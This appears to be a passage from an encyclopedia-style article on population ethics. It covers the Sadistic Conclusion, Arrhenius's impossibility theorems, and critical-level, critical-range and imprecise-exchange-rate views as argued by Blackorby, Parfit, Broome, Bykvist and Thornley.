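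The welfare level can be as low, and the number of lives as large, as anyone likes. A theory satisfies the condition if it can always compare adding a billion lives of agony with adding positive lives, and never ranks the lives of agony as better. It may still favour adding lives of milder suffering in other cases. A theory that fails the condition is therefore much harder to defend than one that merely implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

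Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level fails the condition, since enough lives just above zero will always count for less than a billion terrible lives. The average view also fails, because in a sufficiently large population at welfare level 100, a billion terrible lives barely change the average, while enough lives at level 1 bring it close to 1. Asheim and Zuber's result implies that the versions of rank-discounted utilitarianism with an upper bound on converted welfare satisfy the condition.

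The theorem has four other conditions and does not assume that the ranking is complete:

- Egalitarian Dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: there is a number of people for whom having excellent lives instead of barely good ones outweighs a slight loss to one other person, whoever else exists.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one better-off person can be outweighed by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
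- Weak Quality Addition: for any starting population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group of very bad lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The bounded rank-discounted views violate General Non-Extreme Priority. If enough other people have welfare barely above zero, these views give the best-off almost no weight, so gains to the best-off cannot outweigh even a slight loss to someone with negative welfare.

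In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof. Arrhenius chooses the very bad lives in Weak Quality Addition to suit one starting population, and then uses them with a larger one. Thomas's corrected theorem needs a slightly stronger condition, in which the same very bad lives must work for every starting population. Thomas thinks that violating this condition is nearly as repugnant as violating the original.

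The mistake does not affect an earlier theorem of Arrhenius's that also uses Weak Non-Sadism. Thomas gives a short proof of this theorem, which starts with a fixed group of people at level 3, where life is barely worth living, plus any number of excellent lives. Making some of the fixed group's lives terrible and the rest excellent is no worse by General Non-Extreme Priority, if the rest are numerous enough. Replacing the terrible lives with a huge number of lives at 1 and 2 is no worse by Weak Non-Sadism. Bringing everyone to 2 is then no worse by Non-Elitism, if enough people were at 1. Finally, raising everyone to 3 is better by Egalitarian Dominance. The result is the original group plus a huge number of extra people at 3, and it is better than the original group plus the excellent lives, however many excellent lives there were.

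## Whether the conclusion can be accepted

### The case for acceptance

Every complete ranking involves giving something up, and some economists would rather accept the Sadistic Conclusion than give up critical levels. Blackorby and colleagues defend critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level, knowing that it implies the strong version of that conclusion. Their main reason is existence independence, an axiom stricter than utility independence. It requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the number or welfare of people who exist in both and are equally well off in both.

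Blackorby and colleagues imagine a small group of humans who settle on a distant planet and permanently lose contact with Earth. Nothing the colonists decide affects anyone on Earth. Under existence independence, they can rank the outcomes of a decision by considering only themselves. Under the average view or restricted critical-level utilitarianism, they may also need to know about everyone on Earth. Blackorby and colleagues report that existence independence also rules out critical levels that vary with population size, so only views with one fixed level remain. They think independence matters more than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion.

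They also argue that the strong version is less troubling than it looks. Adding positive lives ranks below adding negative ones only when more positive lives are added, and a critical-level utilitarian already believes that adding more people below the critical level is bad.

Their other argument is that an outcome with average welfare above the critical level always ranks above one with average welfare below it, so if some available outcome is above the level, the best one will never be a population of miserable people. But this doesn't help with the plain version of the conclusion. Suppose ten people are at 100, the critical level is 30, and the only options are to add one person at −1 or two people at 10. Subtracting 30 from each person's welfare and adding up the results gives 669 for the first option and 660 for the second. Adding the bad life is therefore best, even though average welfare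 is at least 85 either way.

Walter Bossert, one of the three economists, returned to the question in 2017. Franz and Spears quote his remark that, for someone who believes in a positive critical level, the two additions are "not very attractive to begin with". A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics goes further, calling the conclusion "practically void of content". The post describes a permanent underclass whose lives are much more limited than everyone else's but just worth living. Many people think it would be bad to create such a class. If they are right, some other bad things must be less bad than creating it, and creating one person with a life slightly below zero could be one of them.

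This defence works only if adding lives worth living can make the world worse. Supporters of the Mere Addition Principle deny this, so the defence gives them no reason to change their minds. It is more useful to people who already reject the principle, since Franz and Spears showed that such people can hardly avoid the Sadistic Conclusion anyway.

Someone might think both additions are bad but that adding the bad life is always worse. A commenter on the post takes this position, arguing that creating a person with a bad life wrongs that person, while creating people with barely good lives wrongs nobody. The post's author replies that the ranking would then jump at zero welfare, even though a stubbed toe or an extra cookie can move a life across that line.

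That is a reasonable answer when the bad life is at −1. But the strong version also covers lives of torture, where a cookie would make no difference. With a critical level of 30, adding one life at −1,000 counts for −1,030, so it ranks above adding 1,031 lives at 29, which together count for −1,031. People can disagree about that ranking, but it is a substantive claim.

### Parfit's two critical views

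Parfit (2016) says in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* that the name "Sadistic Conclusion" is "unfair", because people who hold the view would regret the bad lives. But he rejects the view itself: "I cannot see how this view could be true."

Parfit distinguishes two ways to treat lives that are worth living but below the critical level. On the Negative Critical View, such lives make the world worse. Blackorby and colleagues hold a view of this kind, and it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. On the Neutral Critical View, these lives are neither good nor bad in themselves. Adding them never makes the world worse, so the Sadistic Conclusion does not arise.

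The Neutral Critical View has a different fault, which Parfit calls the Callous Conclusion. If the critical level is 30, a million lives at 29 and a million lives at 1 both have no value, so it would be no worse if people had lives at 1 instead of 29. If the same million people would exist either way, this conclusion also conflicts with the Pareto axiom.

Parfit prefers the view that every life worth living adds value, without limit, but that many lives of high quality are still better than any number of lives of much lower quality. No numerical scale can represent this view, because the combined value of the lesser lives would have to be both unlimited and below a fixed point. Parfit takes this as a reason to stop thinking of value as a scale. Critical-level views seem more extreme to Parfit because they give the lesser lives no value or count them as bad.

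The usual objection to Parfit's view is that a long series of populations, each much larger than the last and only slightly worse off, leads from excellent lives to barely good ones. If each step is an improvement, the last population is better than the first. Parfit replies that comparisons between very different things are imprecise, so "not worse than" is not transitive. For example, being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, but being the less successful writer is still worse than being the more successful one.

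### Broome's neutral level

John Broome's book *Weighing Lives* (2004) adopts a form of critical-level utilitarianism and admits that it has trouble with both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. As Bykvist explains, Broome calls the critical level the neutral level for existence and sets it above zero. Raising it makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept and the Sadistic Conclusion harder to accept. The table shows how large a population just above or just below the level needs to be for these conclusions to follow.

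| Neutral level | Ranks above ten people at 100 | Ranks below ten people at −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 951 people at 6 | 551 people at 4 |
| 30 | 701 people at 31 | 801 people at 29 |
| 80 | 201 people at 81 | 1,301 people at 79 |

If the critical level is 5, a crowd of people with poor lives outranks ten people with excellent lives. If the level is 80, the crowd at 81 has very good lives, but a crowd at 79 ranks below ten people in misery even though its members also have very good lives. Thornley objects in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that no level avoids the problem. A life just above the level and a life just below it may differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. Yet enough of the slightly better lives outrank any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the slightly worse ones rank below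 any population of awful lives.

Broome's reasons for setting the level above zero concern what a life at zero is like and the value of living longer. He did not set it there to escape the Repugnant Conclusion. According to Bykvist, Broome distrusts the intuition against that conclusion because people have a poor grasp of large numbers. Parfit disagrees, arguing that people can believe no number of barely good lives would be enough even if they can't picture billions of them.

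Broome thinks living at zero, where going on is exactly as good as dying, must be a very poor way to live, perhaps as bad as being in a coma. It would be better if a whole life like that never started, so the neutral level for existence must be higher than zero.

Bykvist answers that a life at zero throughout is by definition not bad for the person living it, so Broome must mean that it is bad in some impersonal way. Broome suggests elsewhere that a life in a coma is bad because it is meaningless. But a life at zero throughout could be full of worthwhile projects whose pleasures and frustrations exactly balance. If meaning is part of welfare, a life in a coma is worse than such a life, so its badness is not evidence that a life at zero is bad. If meaning is not part of welfare, Broome is counting something other than welfare, which the book's framework does not allow.

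The argument from longer lives starts with a couple who can either extend their child's life or have a new baby. Most people think the couple should extend the child's life. A positive neutral level, v, seems to explain why. One person living for four periods at a welfare of 1 per period has a value of 4 − v, which is higher than the 4 − 2v for two people living for two periods each at the same welfare.

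Bykvist thinks the intuition depends on the existing child's loss and on what parents owe their children, neither of which has to do with dividing a fixed amount of life among fewer people. A positive level also matches the intuition only if it is very high. Suppose the existing child would lose 40 and the new baby would have a life at 90. With the level at 30, the baby adds 60, so having the baby is better. The level would have to be above 50 to reverse this, and higher still if the baby's life would be blissful. But with a level that high, creating a few miserable people could be better than creating a huge number of nearly blissful ones.

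Bykvist advises Broome to set the level at zero and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome cannot easily reject this advice, because he has already dismissed the intuition against that conclusion. The advice has less force against Blackorby and colleagues, who want a positive level because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Broome softens the choice by treating the neutral level as vague. Suppose it lies somewhere between 0 and 30, with no fact about exactly where. On a common account of vagueness, a statement is definitely true only if it is true wherever one draws the line. The Sadistic Conclusion is false if the neutral level is 0, and the Repugnant Conclusion is false if it is 30, so neither is definitely true.

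But the Repugnant Conclusion is true if the line is at 0, and the Sadistic Conclusion is true if it is any higher, so it is definitely true that at least one of them holds. Someone who finds both unacceptable has little reason to be satisfied with this, even if there is no fact about which one holds.

A critical range avoids this problem by making some populations incomparable. One population is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every critical level in the range. With a range from 0 to 30, adding one life at −1 is never better than adding many lives at 1, because it is worse when the level is 0, so the Sadistic Conclusion is false. The Repugnant Conclusion is also false, because a large population at 1 is worse than ten people at 100 when the level is 30, and so is never better overall.

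A weaker form of sadism remains under the standard critical-range view. Gustafsson (2019) points out in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value* that, for any population of bad lives, some population of good lives is not better. With the same range, a hundred people at −50 are incomparable with 276 people at 1. The bad lives rank higher when the critical level is 30 (−8,000 against −8,004), but the good lives rank higher when it is 0 (276 against −5,000). Such a ranking still violates Arrhenius's Non-Sadism Condition, and the 2011 impossibility theorem also applies to incomplete rankings.

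Gustafsson's solution is to call lives within the range "undistinguished" rather than good, bad or neutral. If the range is 0 to 30, a life at 1 is then not good, so the 276 people are no longer a population of good lives. However, Thornley notes that if all lives are comparable with one another, such a view cannot define good and bad lives by comparing them with a standard life. It could compare them with non-existence instead, but Broome and Bykvist think such comparisons make no sense.

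If the range starts at zero, any population of awful lives is better than some large enough population of lives just below zero. Carlson (1998) drew attention to this mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion in *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics* and, according to Thornley, called it the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Extending the range down to −10 avoids it, but then adding a person at −5 no longer makes a population worse. Blackorby and colleagues find it hard to see why the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant.

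Broome's main objection to ranges is that they make neutrality "greedy", meaning that adding people whose existence is supposed to be neutral can cancel out a harm to someone else. If adding a person within the range is neither good nor bad, then adding that person and harming someone else should be bad overall. But suppose the range runs from 0 to 30, and one person falls from 100 to −100 while fourteen people are added at 15. The new population ranks higher than the original when the critical level is 0, by 110 to 100, and lower when it is 30, so it is not worse than the original. Treating the critical level as vague has a similar effect, since it would not be definitely true that the change was for the worse.

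Thornley shows that good lives can be cancelled out in the same way. Under the same range, a million people at 100 plus seven million at 1 are not better than a million people at −100. The seven million could have lives that contain some happiness and nothing bad. Thornley argues that moving the range does not help, because it will always include some lives with only good things or some with only bad things.

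Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, study a wider class of incomplete rankings. They add up welfare minus a critical level, as before, but one population must beat another by a certain margin to rank above it. The margin depends on the difference in size and is zero when the sizes are equal. A critical level of 15 with a margin of 15 per person gives the same ranking as a critical range from 0 to 30. (A life exactly at the bottom of the range still makes a population worse, and one exactly at the top makes it better. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, trace some mistakes in earlier work to the assumption that the range always matches the levels at which additions are incomparable.)

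The ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion exactly when the margin per person is at least as large as the critical level's distance from zero. With a critical level of 15, adding one life at −1 counts for −16 and adding three lives at 1 counts for −42, a difference of 26. Because the additions differ by two people, a margin of 15 per person requires a difference of 30 to rank one above the other, so they are incomparable. A margin of 10 per person requires only 20, so adding the bad life ranks higher. If the critical level is positive, the ranking also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and with a large enough margin it satisfies the Mere Addition Principle.

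Bossert and colleagues mistakenly state that, with a critical level of zero, any margin above zero avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If the margin is 1 regardless of the difference in size, 102 people at 1 rank above one person at 100, and a large enough crowd at 1 ranks above any happy population. To avoid both conclusions, the margin must keep growing with the difference in size. But then it can grow as large as any loss if enough people join at the critical level. Every ranking in the class that avoids both conclusions is therefore greedy.

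### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley places the incomparability within lives instead. In one example, a parent tells a child to finish a hundred peas before having dessert. The trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and this may still be true with one pea fewer. Thornley concludes that there is often no precise rate at which good things make up for bad ones.

In the simplest version, only happiness and suffering matter. The value of a life with happiness h and suffering s is

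wh − (1 − w)s,

where w is the weight on happiness and can be anything from, say, 0.4 to 0.6. One life is at least as good as another only if it is so at every weight in that range. A population's value at each weight is the sum of the values of its members' lives, and populations are comparable only when every weight gives the same verdict. A life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is incomparable with a life that has 10 and 6. The calmer life is better when w is 0.4, by 1 to 0.4, and the more turbulent life is better when w is 0.6, by 3.6 to 2.

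Thornley counts a life as good if it is better than a blank life, which contains nothing good or bad. Adding a life improves a population under the same condition, so adding good lives is always an improvement, adding bad lives is always a loss, and the Sadistic Conclusion cannot arise. Blank lives count for zero at every weight, so they cannot cancel out anything, but lives with both happiness and suffering can. A life with 6 units of suffering is good if it has at least 9 units of happiness and bad if it has at most 4. In between, it is neither, and adding enough such lives can keep a loss elsewhere from making the overall result worse. Thornley finds this kind of greediness acceptable because only lives that contain something bad can cancel out goodness.

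On this view, a life with one unit of happiness and no suffering is good, and a life with eight units of happiness and seven of suffering is neither good nor bad, yet the two are incomparable. This is odd, but Thornley accepts it because a slight improvement to either life would not settle which is better.

Thornley's view also implies the Repugnant Conclusion. At every weight, 101 lives with one unit of happiness and no suffering rank above one life with 100 units and no suffering. Thornley argues that people misjudge such lives when they picture an ordinary person living on Muzak and potatoes, Parfit's image of a drab existence. That person would be bored, and boredom is a form of suffering. A better picture is dreamless sleep with a gumdrop's worth of pleasure added. For lives without suffering, then, Thornley's view agrees with Bykvist's recommendation to Broome that the critical level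 is zero and enough tiny pleasures outweigh any number of wonderful lives.
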